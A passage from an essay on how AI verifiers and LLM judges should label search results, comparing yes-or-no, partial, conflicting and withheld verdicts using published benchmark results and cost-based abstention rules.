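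The choice of scale seems to matter. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares scores given by people and language models on three scales. Overall agreement was strongest on the 0–5 scale and weakest on the 0–10 scale. A designer who adds grades has to decide how many, and that decision affects how reliable the verifier looks.

Of RuVerBench's 2,458 items, 1,615 concern research reports and 843 concern records of AI agents doing programming tasks. Each item pairs one output with one criterion. Before any labelling, Peng and colleagues removed criteria that depended on taste, relied on missing information, or combined several independent conditions. For example, they dropped "use the most up-to-date information" when nothing specified which date or source counted as current. They removed about 6% of the original criteria as too ambiguous or impossible to verify.

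Hired annotators and an internal group then labelled every item separately. The two groups agreed on 90.4% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence.

The researchers tested 18 models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A model that always answered yes would score 50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest on research reports, at 94.7%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored highest on programming, at 89.4%. The two groups of human annotators averaged 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels. The best models did very well, given that this comparison favours the annotators, whose own labels went into the final ones.

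Partial cases were still hard to judge, even with only two labels. The guidelines told annotators to answer "not satisfied" if an output left out a required detail, but models often treated partial evidence as fully satisfying a criterion. They also made the opposite mistake of adding requirements that the criterion didn't contain.

Strong models also made different mistakes. The errors of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on programming. On research reports, Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting, while the other two often accepted near-matches. Replacing one model with another may therefore change what counts as a "yes".

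The high agreement also depends partly on the filtering. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that RuVerBench leaves out some of the ambiguity that verifiers face in real use. The criterion "has at least 500 employees" specifies no date, so it might have failed their filter. Supporters of binary verdicts could reasonably reply that the designer should add a date to the criterion rather than add a third label to the verdicts.

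### Agreement with two labels and with three

Two studies compare graded and yes-or-no verdicts on the same judgments. In both, language models judge reports by deep research systems, which search the web in many steps and write long answers. For *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the data company Scale AI, experts wrote 101 research prompts and 2,593 criteria for judging the answers. Three commercial systems answered every prompt, producing 303 reports. Nine expert annotators supplied the reference labels, and three language models judged whether each report satisfied, partially satisfied or did not satisfy each criterion.

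The macro-F1 between models and annotators was about 0.72 to 0.76 with two labels and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. The two-label results come from merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied"; the judges did not answer a separate yes-or-no question.

The merge lowered every system's score, because a partial verdict had earned half credit, but it did not change their order.

| System | Score with three labels | Score with two labels |
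|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.664 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 0.566 | 0.487 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good systems from bad ones. The scores fit that conclusion, and the gaps between systems are slightly wider with two labels. But the test covered only three systems, and each score averages over thousands of verdicts, so it can hide many changes to individual ones. Those changes may not matter to someone comparing research systems, but someone checking a particular company needs that company's verdict to be right.

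Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, found the same pattern. Their benchmark has 144 research tasks, with criteria that a language model wrote from links between Wikipedia articles. They tested three models as judges by comparing them with people on 3,695 judgments from 12 reports, each on a different field. All three models agreed more closely with people when using two labels than when using more. The table gives macro-F1 for both studies, with a range where Sharma and colleagues report a separate figure for each research system.

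| Study | Judge | Two labels | Three labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | GPT-5 | 0.72–0.73 | 0.54–0.55 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72–0.74 | 0.53 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72–0.76 | 0.56–0.57 |
| Huang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

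Choosing between two labels is an easier task than choosing among three, which may explain some of the difference.

Ten annotators with PhD-level training made the reference labels, according to the appendix to DRBench Pro. Two of them gave each item one of the three labels without seeing each other's answers or the models' verdicts, and a third settled any disagreement. As in the earlier study, the researchers made the two-label version by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied".

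Before the third annotator stepped in, Cohen's kappa on the three labels was 0.841, slightly higher than the 0.808 that RuVerBench's annotators reached on two labels, although the tasks differed. The three-label annotators had a written definition of "partially satisfied", which applied when a report contained a real part of what the criterion asked for but left out something essential. People seem able to apply a middle label quite consistently when it is defined like this.

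The models scored lower with a third label, some by much more than others. Macro-F1 fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 23.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which dropped from second place to last. The case for two labels therefore depends partly on which model does the judging.

Huang and colleagues settled on a mixed design in which the judge still chooses among three labels, but only "satisfied" counts towards a system's score. The partial verdicts remain on record.

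### Where to draw the line

A scheme with three ordered labels (full, partial and none) has two boundaries, and merging partial with either of the other labels removes one of them. Suppose two raters disagree on 20 of 100 criteria, 12 times between full and partial and 8 times between partial and none. Counting partial as "no" leaves 12 disagreements, and counting it as "yes" leaves 8.

*AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much it matters where the line between yes and no falls. The benchmark tests systems that collect evidence from the works of five Chinese prose writers. A model judge scores each answer from 0 to 3. A score of 1 means the answer covers about half of the key claims or fewer, and a 2 means it covers most of them.

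To check the judge, one annotator scored 200 answers on the same scale. Most disagreements involved scores of 1 and 2, and Wu and colleagues call the boundary between them inherently subjective. They consider a split into correct and incorrect answers more robust. With that split, the annotator and the judge agreed 82% of the time.

The finding supports the complaint that raters draw the line for partial credit differently. But Wu and colleagues count scores of 2 and 3 as correct and scores of 0 and 1 as incorrect, which puts their cutoff between 1 and 2, where most of the disagreements occurred. Each of those disagreements therefore becomes a disagreement between correct and incorrect. Accepting only a score of 3 would avoid this, but any disagreement between a 2 and a 3 would then affect the verdict. The study also used only one human annotator, so we can't tell from it how often two people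 would have disagreed.

Another study, *Towards Automated Fact-Checking of Real-World Claims* (Sahitaj, Maab and colleagues, 2025), tested models on 17,856 claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models received web search results for each claim and chose from five, three or two labels in separate runs. The five labels were true, mostly true, half true, mostly false and false, with PolitiFact's harshest rating merged into "false".

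The best model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, scored a macro-F1 of 0.351 with five labels, 0.550 with three and 0.747 with two. The study's baselines for the three schemes were 0.2, 0.333 and 0.5, so the model's margin over the baseline also grew, from 0.15 to 0.22 to 0.25. Unlike the two studies of research reports, this one shows how a model performs when its prompt offers only two options.

Sahitaj and colleagues also used a language model to rate the explanations that accompanied the verdicts, and found no measurable difference in quality between the labelling schemes. This is encouraging for designers who want to give a simple verdict and put the details in the explanation, at least for readers who read the explanation.

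However, the study counted "half true" claims, nearly 20% of the total, as "mostly true". PolitiFact uses "half true" for claims that are partially accurate but leave out important details or take things out of context. The study therefore treats partial truth as a yes, whereas studies of research reports, such as the one by Sharma and colleagues, treat partial satisfaction as a no. A binary verdict is hard to interpret unless its designer says how partial cases were counted.

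### Splitting a criterion into parts

Supporters of yes-or-no verdicts replace the middle label by splitting a compound criterion into separate criteria, each covering one condition. Suppose a user wants companies with at least 500 employees and headquarters in Germany, and the search finds a company with 620 employees and headquarters in Austria. A graded verifier might return "partially met". With two separate criteria, the verifier returns "yes" for the headcount and "no" for the location. The user learns which condition failed, and nobody has to decide whether meeting part of the criterion is enough.

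Yes-or-no verdicts have a longer history in grading AI answers. Malaquias Jr. et al. (2026) explain in *Prosa* that an overall score forces a judge to weigh many qualities at once, while a verdict on one criterion is easier to get. They describe an earlier benchmark, InfoBench, that broke each instruction into pass-or-fail requirements and scored each answer by the share it met.

A Google study of AI answers about metabolic health compared Likert scales, on which raters choose a point along a range, with a larger set of precise yes-or-no questions. *A Scalable Framework for Evaluating Health Language Models* reports that the yes-or-no questions led to higher agreement among experts, among non-experts, and in automated grading, and took about half the time. Because the researchers changed both the questions and the answer options, the result can't show how much each change contributed, but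 supporters of binary verdicts recommend making both.

Once a criterion is split into parts, the designer needs a rule for combining the results. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested giving each part an equal share of the points. They had the same model grade the same answers before and after splitting criteria from HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark.

Splitting "all of the following" criteria into separate criteria raised scores by 18.9 points on the affected conversations, because answers could then earn credit for some of the parts. Splitting "at least one of the following" criteria lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points. For example, an answer that gave one of three acceptable items might have earned all 6 points under the original wording but would earn only 2 after the split. The ranking of the six models did not change.

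Dixit and Hosseini recommend splitting bundled requirements into separate items and dividing the points among them, but they acknowledge that whoever wrote a criterion may have meant "at least one of". A search filter should probably keep the original "and" or "or". If a user asks for companies with an office in Berlin or Munich, a company with an office only in Munich fully meets the criterion, so a score of one half would be misleading.

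It isn't always obvious which criteria need splitting. When Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to find criteria that bundled several requirements, the share of criteria each model flagged ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%. Even "has at least 500 employees" could become separate questions about permanent staff, contractors and subsidiaries. Splitting therefore still requires judgement, but the designer can make that judgement once, before the search, and apply it to every company.

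Letting a language model rewrite the criteria is risky. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples inside a criterion, such as the name of a relevant policy, raised macro-F1 on two labels by 1 to 3 points. When a language model expanded and reworded the criteria, macro-F1 fell by 19 to 22 points. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), an editor model split criteria into parts and rewrote clauses that a panel of model judges had disagreed on. The judges then agreed more with one another but not more with people. A designer who measures only agreement among verifiers could mistake this for an improvement.

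### When sources contradict each other on one fact

Splitting a criterion can't resolve a contradiction about a single fact. Suppose the company's filing lists 480 permanent employees in June and a news report gives 620 for the same month and type of staff. The criterion "had at least 500 permanent employees in June" already covers only one fact on one date, so splitting it wouldn't produce a part that one source confirms and the other doesn't address.

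Before this point, it still helps to use separate criteria for permanent staff and contractors, or for different dates, because this can show that the sources only seem to contradict each other.

A supporter of binary verdicts could also split the check by source. The verifier would judge whether each source shows at least 500 employees, answering "no" for the filing and "yes" for the news report. People could label both questions consistently, and the two answers would preserve the disagreement. But the user asked about the company, so the system still needs a rule for combining the answers into one verdict. If the sources are equally recent and credible, dates and credibility can't break the tie. If the program instead returns "conflicting" whenever the answers differ, the scheme has a third label, although no model or rater has to choose it.

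If the final verdict must be yes or no, "no" has to cover several situations. Under RuVerBench's guidelines, annotators choose "not satisfied" when the required evidence is absent, contradicted, incomplete or insufficient. This works well for grading a report, where the question is whether the report contains what it should. In a company search, the same "no" would apply to a company whose headcount of 120 fails the requirement, a company that publishes no headcount and a company with two contradictory figures, even though each case calls for a different next step.

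The studies that favour two labels do not test how a judge handles sources that disagree. Sharma, Huang, Peng and their colleagues all had judges check a fixed output for required content or behaviour. Sahitaj and colleagues did supply web search results, some of which may have conflicted. But their reference labels record how true a claim is, so a correct verdict doesn't show whether the model noticed any opposing evidence.

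A yes-or-no verdict can still make sense for contradictory sources if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A sales team looking for companies with at least 500 employees to phone loses little by including one with 480, so its verifier could return "yes" whenever a credible source supports the criterion. For a grant that only companies of that size may receive, the verifier could return "no" until the contradiction is resolved. In both cases the designer has chosen the answer in advance, based on which mistake is worse, and the verifier only has to detect that the sources disagree.

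## The case for partial and conflicting labels

When sources disagree about a company's headcount, a sales team and a grant office may want opposite verdicts, and a yes-or-no answer can suit only one of them. If the verifier returns "conflicting", each can apply its own rule. Supporters of graded verdicts therefore want the verifier to describe the evidence and leave the decision to its users.

They also argue that if the right label isn't among a verifier's options, it has to give a wrong answer, however carefully it reads the sources. Once a scheme merges two labels, nobody can tell from the verdict which one applied.

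### When the right label is missing

Xu tested how models judge 285 AVeriTeC claims when they have no "conflicting" label to choose. The dataset's annotators had labelled 150 claims conflicting, 35 "not enough evidence", 50 supported and 50 refuted. Three models acted as judges and voted as a panel: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The judges did not search. Each prompt contained the questions and answers that the annotators had collected, so if a judge took one side, it was not because a search had missed evidence for the other.

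| Labels offered | Judge | Took a side on conflicting claims | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, without "conflicting" | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | 84.0% | 84% |
| Three, without "conflicting" | Panel | 88.7% | 95% |
| Four | Panel | 18.7% | 78% |

The design of the test guarantees part of this result, because a judge without the "conflicting" label could only take a side or answer "not enough evidence", and both counted as wrong. The high figures do show that the judges seldom answered "not enough evidence", which would at least have warned a reader that the question was open.

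Xu's prompt also strongly encouraged the judges to use the fourth label. It listed four situations that call for "conflicting", told the judges not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples that all ended in "conflicting". Even so, the panel still took a side on 18.7% of conflicting claims, down from 88.7%, and that drop reflects the combined effect of the label and these instructions.

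In this prompt, "conflicting" also covers claims that are only partly true. One worked example is the claim that a country had 75,000 flu deaths in 2019 and almost none in 2020. The statement about 2020 is right, but the true number for 2019 was 21,909. The sources don't contradict each other, so "partially supported" would describe the claim better.

Xu repeated the comparison on a second set of claims, including 100 with conflicting evidence, made by joining a supporting and an opposing sentence from Wikipedia. The panel took a side on 77% of these 100 claims without the label and 30% with it. Each pair of sentences came from the same article before and after an edit, so in some cases the newer sentence may have been right.

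With the extra label, the panel's accuracy on the claims that the annotators had marked supported or refuted fell from 95% to 78%, largely because it called 17 of the 100 claims conflicting. This drop would matter a good deal in ordinary use, because conflicting claims made up over half of Xu's sample but only 6.3% of the AVeriTeC test claims. If the same rates held for 1,000 claims with the test set's mix, the panel would correctly label about 49 more conflicting claims but get about 150 more of the others wrong.

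On these numbers, the "conflicting" label would be worth adding only if a false "refuted" did more than three times as much harm as a false "conflicting". Supporters can reply that a false "refuted" does more harm because it gives readers no reason to check the sources, while a false "conflicting" sends them to read sources that turn out to agree. Among claims with enough evidence, the label would raise accuracy if more than about 18% were conflicting. A less insistent prompt would also change the calculation.

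### What a merged label hides

AVeriTeC labels as "conflicting" the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. According to the annotators' evidence, this is false for healthy people, but wearing an N-95 mask for a long time could be a problem for patients who already have lung disease. "Refuted" is a fair summary for most readers but not for those patients. Offering a "conflicting" label doesn't guarantee that they will see the qualification, since Xu's panel answered "refuted" even when "conflicting" was available.

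Someone who prefers binary verdicts would split the claim into one about healthy people and one about lung patients. That works well once somebody knows the distinction matters, but often this only becomes clear when the search returns evidence on both sides. A verdict of "conflicting" can show the designer which claims need splitting.

The same loss of information occurs in a company search. In the table, the criterion is "has at least 500 employees and headquarters in Germany", and the binary verifier is assumed to return "no" unless the evidence establishes both parts.

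| What the search found | Binary verdict | Graded verdict | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 employees, headquarters in Austria | no | not met | Drop the company |
| No headcount and no address | no | insufficient | Search again |
| 480 and 620 employees in the same month, headquarters in Germany | no | conflicting | Find out whom each source counted |
| 620 employees, headquarters in Austria | no | partially met | Ask the user how much the location matters |

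A program that sorts thousands of companies can use the graded labels to send the second company back for another search and the third to a person.

Graded verdicts can also be converted into binary ones later, but not the reverse. In part of the study by Thakur and colleagues, human judges labelled 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and a cited passage. Their labels can be used to calculate both the share of passages that fully supported the sentence (41%) and the share that supported at least some of it (65%). With a yes-or-no question, the organisers would have had to choose one of these definitions before judging began, and would have lost the other figure. Huang and colleagues use this advantage in their mixed design.

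This argument assumes that raters use the middle label fairly consistently, since otherwise some of the detail the scheme preserves is noise. But raters with only two labels also have to classify partial cases, and they don't always agree on how.

### Two labels still leave a boundary

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) shows how much judges can disagree when they answer yes or no. The researchers trained a language model to write plans for scientific projects, then asked 25 machine-learning experts to assess plans for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. The experts answered yes or no to whether a plan met each of ten requirements, such as working without manual intervention. Three models, GPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, judged the same requirements.

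Each model agreed with the majority of experts 89% to 98% of the time when the majority said that a plan failed a requirement, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the majority said that it satisfied the requirement. Cohen's kappa between each model and the experts ranged from 0.10 to 0.25, which is very low for a task with two labels and written guidelines.

Under the guidelines, the experts were supposed to be strict and mark a requirement as unsatisfied if the plan had any weakness relevant to it. But they generally accepted a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models had to list any of seven general faults in the relevant part of the plan, such as missing detail, weak justification or needless cost, and a single fault meant that the requirement wasn't satisfied. Goel and colleagues think the gap between the experts and the models probably comes from interpreting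 partial fulfilment differently.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by offering a middle label. If the experts had been able to mark requirements as "addressed with weaknesses", the researchers could have checked whether the models' extra rejections fell on those requirements. The models may also have found faults that the experts missed, or listed trivial ones because the prompt asked for faults.

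In RuVerBench, by contrast, models often accepted partial evidence as full satisfaction. Without a partial label, then, partial cases can end up under "yes" or "no", depending on the judge, the prompt and the task, and the verdicts alone don't show where those cases went.

An audit of AI search shows the disputed cases more clearly because its judges had to give a reason for each negative verdict. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) collected 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. Three models compared each claim with the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. They labelled it "supported" or gave one of several reasons why it was not, including "contradicted", "unverifiable" and "overstated". A claim is overstated if it exaggerates the certainty or scope of what the video conveys. For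 example, the claim that stretching eases back pain is overstated if the video says that it does so in some people.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 found 12.2% to 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject area, while Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast found only 3.7% to 6.5%. These totals don't separate overstated claims from invented facts, and 60% to 66% of GPT-5.2's negative verdicts were for overstated claims. Leaving those out would reduce its highest figure, for general-knowledge questions, from 18.7% to about 7.4%, which is close to the other models' totals.

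One human annotator also disagreed with GPT-5.2. In a sample of 102 claims, the annotator accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had rejected, which Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello read as borderline cases of overstatement. A more precise definition of "supported" might help the judges agree more often. But a yes-or-no verdict would still group exaggerated claims with either accurate claims or claims the video never mentions, and a user correcting an answer would treat all three differently.

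### What is half a match worth?

Averaging the verdicts requires a numerical weight for partial support, which Thakur and colleagues set at 0.5. A different weight would change the scores of the earlier three-sentence answer, which has one fully supported sentence, one partially supported sentence and one without a citation. If w is the weight of partial support, the answer's weighted precision is (w + 1) / 2 and its weighted recall is (w + 1) / 3.

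| Weight of partial support | Weighted precision | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (partial counts as "no") | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 (partial counts as "yes") | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Thakur and colleagues don't explain why they chose 0.5. One possible justification is that a partially supporting passage supports about half of its sentence on average. Their definition requires only that the passage support some of the information, so a sentence with one supported fact out of six qualifies, as does one with five out of six. Researchers could check the average by counting the supported facts in a sample of partial cases, and it might well not be half.

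The weight given to partial support could also be justified by how useful the passage is to the user. A passage that confirms most of a sentence may be nearly as useful as full confirmation to a journalist looking for leads, but a passage that confirms only the drug may be of little use to a doctor checking a drug and its dose. On this view, the right weight depends on the user, and 0.5 is just a convenient default.

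The weight given to partial support can decide which of two systems scores higher. Suppose each system writes ten sentences with one citation each. System A has six fully supported sentences and four unsupported ones. System B has three fully supported, six partially supported and one unsupported. If partial support has a weight of 0.5, both systems score 0.6. A scores higher at any lower weight, and B at any higher one.

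As a precaution, evaluators can also calculate the scores with partial verdicts weighted at 0 and at 1. If the same system leads at both extremes, it leads at every weight in between. Sharma and colleagues tested only the weight of 0, by counting partial verdicts as failures, and the order of their three research systems didn't change.

None of these justifications applies to "conflicting", which isn't halfway between yes and no, so it makes more sense to report the share of conflicting cases separately.

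### Evidence from longer scales

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* offers some evidence that fewer options do not always produce better agreement. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six existing tests covering sentence similarity, toxic language, moral choices, summaries, truthfulness and chatbot answers.

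The researchers compared the students' average score for each item with the models' average, using the intraclass correlation coefficient. Like weighted kappa, this measure penalizes large differences more than small ones, and a value of 1 means identical scores. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale, so agreement was higher on the longest scale than on the middle one.

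The best scale also depended on the task. The 0–5 scale was best on four of the six tests, but 0–100 was best for sentence similarity and 0–10 for chatbot answers. Agreement varied much more between tasks than between scales. On the 0–5 scale alone, it ranged from 0.517 for chatbot answers to 0.905 for sentence similarity.

This is weak support for graded verdicts in search verification. The study had no yes-or-no scale, so it can't show whether six options are better than two. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, so someone using the 0–5 scale could answer 3.7 and wasn't limited to six labels. None of the tasks involved checking a criterion against conflicting sources. The study does suggest that designers should test any scale, including a binary one, on their own task before relying on it.

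### Building a grade from smaller judgments

A designer can combine separate grades for different aspects of a passage instead of asking a model for an overall grade directly. Farzi tested a method that uses four aspects. For the query "Do larger lobsters become tougher when cooked?", one passage warns that overcooked lobster tails turn tough and chewy. Another says that the best meat comes from the knuckle because the tail can be tough.

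The model gave both passages 1 for exactness, since neither mentions size, and 2 for topicality. The first passage got 2 for both coverage and contextual fit, and the second got 1 for each. Their totals are 7 and 5, which give labels of 2 and 1. The version that combines the grades with another prompt returned the same labels, and so did the human assessors. The passages' grades differ only in coverage and contextual fit, so anyone who doubts the result can check those two grades.

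Farzi used the labels to rank search systems and got almost the same order as with human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Individual labels were much less reliable. Across 4,412 query-passage pairs, 39% of the labels matched the human ones and 38% were one step away. The other 23% were two or three steps away, and 92% of those were too lenient. Most of the errors presumably affected all the search systems in a similar way and so hardly changed their order, but someone checking a single company can still be misled by a wrong label.

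The ranking result is also weak evidence that the division into parts helped, because the topicality grade alone produced an equally accurate ranking with the same small model, Meta's Llama 3 8B. The full method took more than five times as long as a rival method that uses a single prompt. Its main advantage for a verifier is that a person can inspect the parts.

Adding up grades to check a criterion is risky because a high grade on one part can make up for a failure on another. The first lobster passage received a 2 although it didn't include whether size matters. Similarly, a company could get a good total because of excellent evidence that it has 620 employees, even if its headquarters were in the wrong country.

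Fixed rules avoid this problem. A verifier could first decide whether the evidence supports each part of the criterion, refutes it, does both or does neither. A program would then apply these rules in order:

1. If any part has evidence both for and against it, return "conflicting".
2. If the evidence supports every part, return "met".
3. If it supports only some parts, return "partially met".
4. If it supports none and refutes at least one, return "not met".
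5. Otherwise, return "insufficient".

These rules produce the four graded verdicts in the company table above. They also use the kind of narrow questions that supporters of binary verdicts recommend, and no rater has to decide how much of a criterion is enough for "partially met".

The order of the rules is still a choice. If sources give contradictory headcounts for a company headquartered in Austria, the verifier would label it "conflicting", even though it fails the location requirement whatever its size. A user who insists on both conditions would want "not met", but a user who might accept Austria would want to know about the headcounts. The verifier can serve both users by returning a verdict on each condition along with the overall label.

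## The case for withholding a verdict

Labels such as "partially met" and "conflicting" let a verifier describe the evidence more precisely, but it still has to choose a label and can choose the wrong one. Supporters of withholding think a verifier should issue a verdict only when it has good enough grounds, and otherwise pass the case to a stronger model or a person.

In Xu's design, the model judges produce a verdict, and a separate program decides whether the system may release it as its answer. Withholding a verdict therefore differs from answering "insufficient", which is itself a verdict on the evidence. A verifier can answer "insufficient" with complete confidence if no page mentions a company's headcount. It might withhold a verdict on the company with three headcounts because it can't tell whether to rely on the filing or the news report.

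### When a review is worth its cost

The usual rule for deciding when to withhold a verdict comes from research on machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned penalties in advance to the consequences of a system's decisions and looked for the system with the lowest expected penalty.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $10, a human review costs $2 and a correct verdict costs nothing. Let the verifier's confidence p be the probability that its verdict is right. Issuing the verdict then costs (1 − p) × $10 on average, which is less than a review at a confidence of 0.9 ($1) but more at 0.7 ($3). The two options cost the same at 0.8, so the verifier should withhold its verdict whenever its confidence is below 0.8. In general, the threshold is 1 − r/w, where r is the cost of a review and w is the cost of a wrong verdict.

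For a yes-or-no criterion, this means answering "met" if the probability that the company meets it is above 0.8, answering "not met" if it is below 0.2, and withholding a verdict in between. The verifier doesn't need an exact probability. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

The two kinds of mistake can also carry different penalties. For the grant limited to companies with at least 500 employees, a wrong "met" might carry a penalty of 20 and a wrong "not met" only 5. If the penalty for a review is still 2, the verifier should answer "met" when the probability that the company meets the requirement is above 0.9 and "not met" when it is below 0.4. The sales team would probably want the larger penalty on a wrong "not met".

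*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, describes two limits of the rule. With two possible verdicts, the penalty for a review must be less than half the penalty for a mistake, because otherwise random guessing would do at least as well. The rule is also unsuitable when the confidence scores are only estimates, as they always are for a language model. If a model is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.9, the actual average penalty for those verdicts is 3, and the verifier should have withheld them.

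The penalty for a review must also include the reviewer's mistakes. If reviewers are wrong in 5% of cases, the penalty rises to 2.5 and the threshold falls to 0.75.

### Coverage and the error rate among decided cases

Two figures describe a verifier that can withhold a verdict. Coverage is the share of cases in which it gives one, and the selective error rate is the share of its verdicts that are wrong.

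The table shows an invented verifier that checks 100 companies. Its confidence is 0.95 for 40 of them, 0.85 for 20, 0.75 for 20 and 0.6 for 20, and its accuracy at each level equals its confidence. A wrong verdict again counts as a loss of 10 and a review as a loss of 2.

| Withhold below | Coverage | Wrong verdicts | Selective error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never withhold | 100% | 18 | 18% | 180 |
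| 0.7 | 80% | 10 | 12.5% | 140 |
| 0.8 | 60% | 5 | 8.3% | 130 |
| 0.9 | 40% | 2 | 5% | 140 |
| Always withhold | 0% | 0 | none | 200 |

A higher threshold lowers both coverage and the error rate. Chow's threshold of 0.8 gives the lowest total cost. Raising it to 0.9 would prevent three more mistakes, saving 30, but would require 20 more reviews, costing 40. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) derived a general relation for calculating an optimal system's error rate from how often it rejects cases at each threshold.

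Withholding low-confidence verdicts is only worthwhile if the verifier tends to assign higher confidence to right verdicts than to wrong ones. If it assigned a confidence of 0.82 to its verdicts on all 100 companies, every threshold would either release all 18 mistakes or send every company to a reviewer.

### Passing cases to a stronger judge

When one model withholds a verdict, another model can try the case before a person does. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used three language models, from cheapest to most expensive: Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The task was to judge which of two texts people would prefer. If a model's confidence was below its threshold, the case went to the next model, and if GPT-4's confidence was also too low, the system gave no verdict.

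Models tend to be overconfident when asked how sure they are. Jung and colleagues instead asked each model the same question up to five times, each time showing it a few examples of a different annotator's choices. They measured confidence as the average probability the model gave to its preferred answer. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between its confidence and how often it agreed with people.

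The method also has a statistical guarantee. A program starts with a very high threshold and lowers it step by step, using about 500 cases that people have already judged. At each step, it calculates how high the model's true rate of disagreement with people could plausibly be. For instance, if a model disagreed with people on 5 of 100 cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 9%. The program stops before this upper estimate exceeds the limit the user has set.

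For summaries, Jung and colleagues set a target of 90% agreement with people. Their system issued verdicts on 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, in line with the promised 90%. When they set GPT-4's threshold without the margin for chance, it decided a similar share of cases (57.7%) but met the target in only 47.5% of splits. On chatbot answers, GPT-4 agreed with people 77.8% of the time when it judged every case. With a target of 80%, the three-model system decided 77.6% of cases and agreed with people on 80.2% of those, at about a fifth of the cost.

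The guarantee covers the decided cases as a whole, so it could hold even if the verifier made many mistakes on a rare kind of case. Conflicting claims make up 6.3% of the AVeriTeC test set. A verifier that decided every claim and wrongly took a side on all the conflicting ones could still have an error rate below 10% if it was wrong on fewer than 4% of the others. A designer who cares about conflicts would need a separate error limit for them, and enough labelled conflicts to set it. The guarantee also assumes that future cases resemble the labelled ones.

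If the verifier is unsure because it lacks information, another search may help more than a stronger model. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, had small models judge whether answers to factual questions were correct. Each model first judged from memory. If it was too uncertain, it read three web search results and tried again. If it was still too uncertain, it withheld its verdict. The researchers chose the two uncertainty thresholds together on labelled data to keep the error rate, counted only over the verdicts the model gave, below a chosen limit.

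The table shows how much an 8-billion-parameter model could decide at each limit on two sets of questions. HotpotQA is harder because its questions combine facts from several pages.

| Highest allowed error rate | Coverage on TriviaQA | Coverage on HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12% | 0% |
| 10% | 63% | 4% |
| 15% | 91% | 49% |
| 20% | 100% | 74% |
| 25% | 100% | 96% |

With errors limited to 20%, the option to search raised coverage from 59% to 100% on TriviaQA and from 5% to 74% on HotpotQA. The average error rate stayed within the limit in all 32 combinations of models and question sets. But if the limit were 5%, this verifier would leave nearly all cases to people, and Badshah and colleagues did not test what people would do with them. Each question had a known correct answer, so the results don't show how the method would handle a conflict that has none.

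*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much money a cheap first judge can save with current models. JEV is a decision model, so it returns only a verdict and probabilities. It costs about $0.04 per thousand judgments, compared with $12 for OpenAI's GPT-6. The system kept JEV's verdict when JEV was confident and otherwise sent the case to GPT-6. It sent 31% of 1,610 pairs of answers to GPT-6. The combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much.

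The saving depended heavily on the task. JEV left 25% of pairs for GPT-6 to judge in a general benchmark, 65% in one covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming, and 74% in two new tests of correctness. In those last two, the combination exactly matched GPT-6's accuracy but cost only a quarter less.

### When confidence misses a conflict

Chow's rule assumes that a verifier is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. This assumption can fail when sources conflict. When Xu's panel answered "refuted" to the claim that face masks cause hypoxia, despite the exception for some lung patients, its average confidence was 0.96. That verdict would have passed a threshold of 0.8, and in Xu's tests confidence thresholds still left many such mistakes.

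In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) tested six open-weight models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on 920 yes-or-no health questions. Each question had one web page that supported the correct answer and one that contradicted it, and the models answered from different combinations of these pages.

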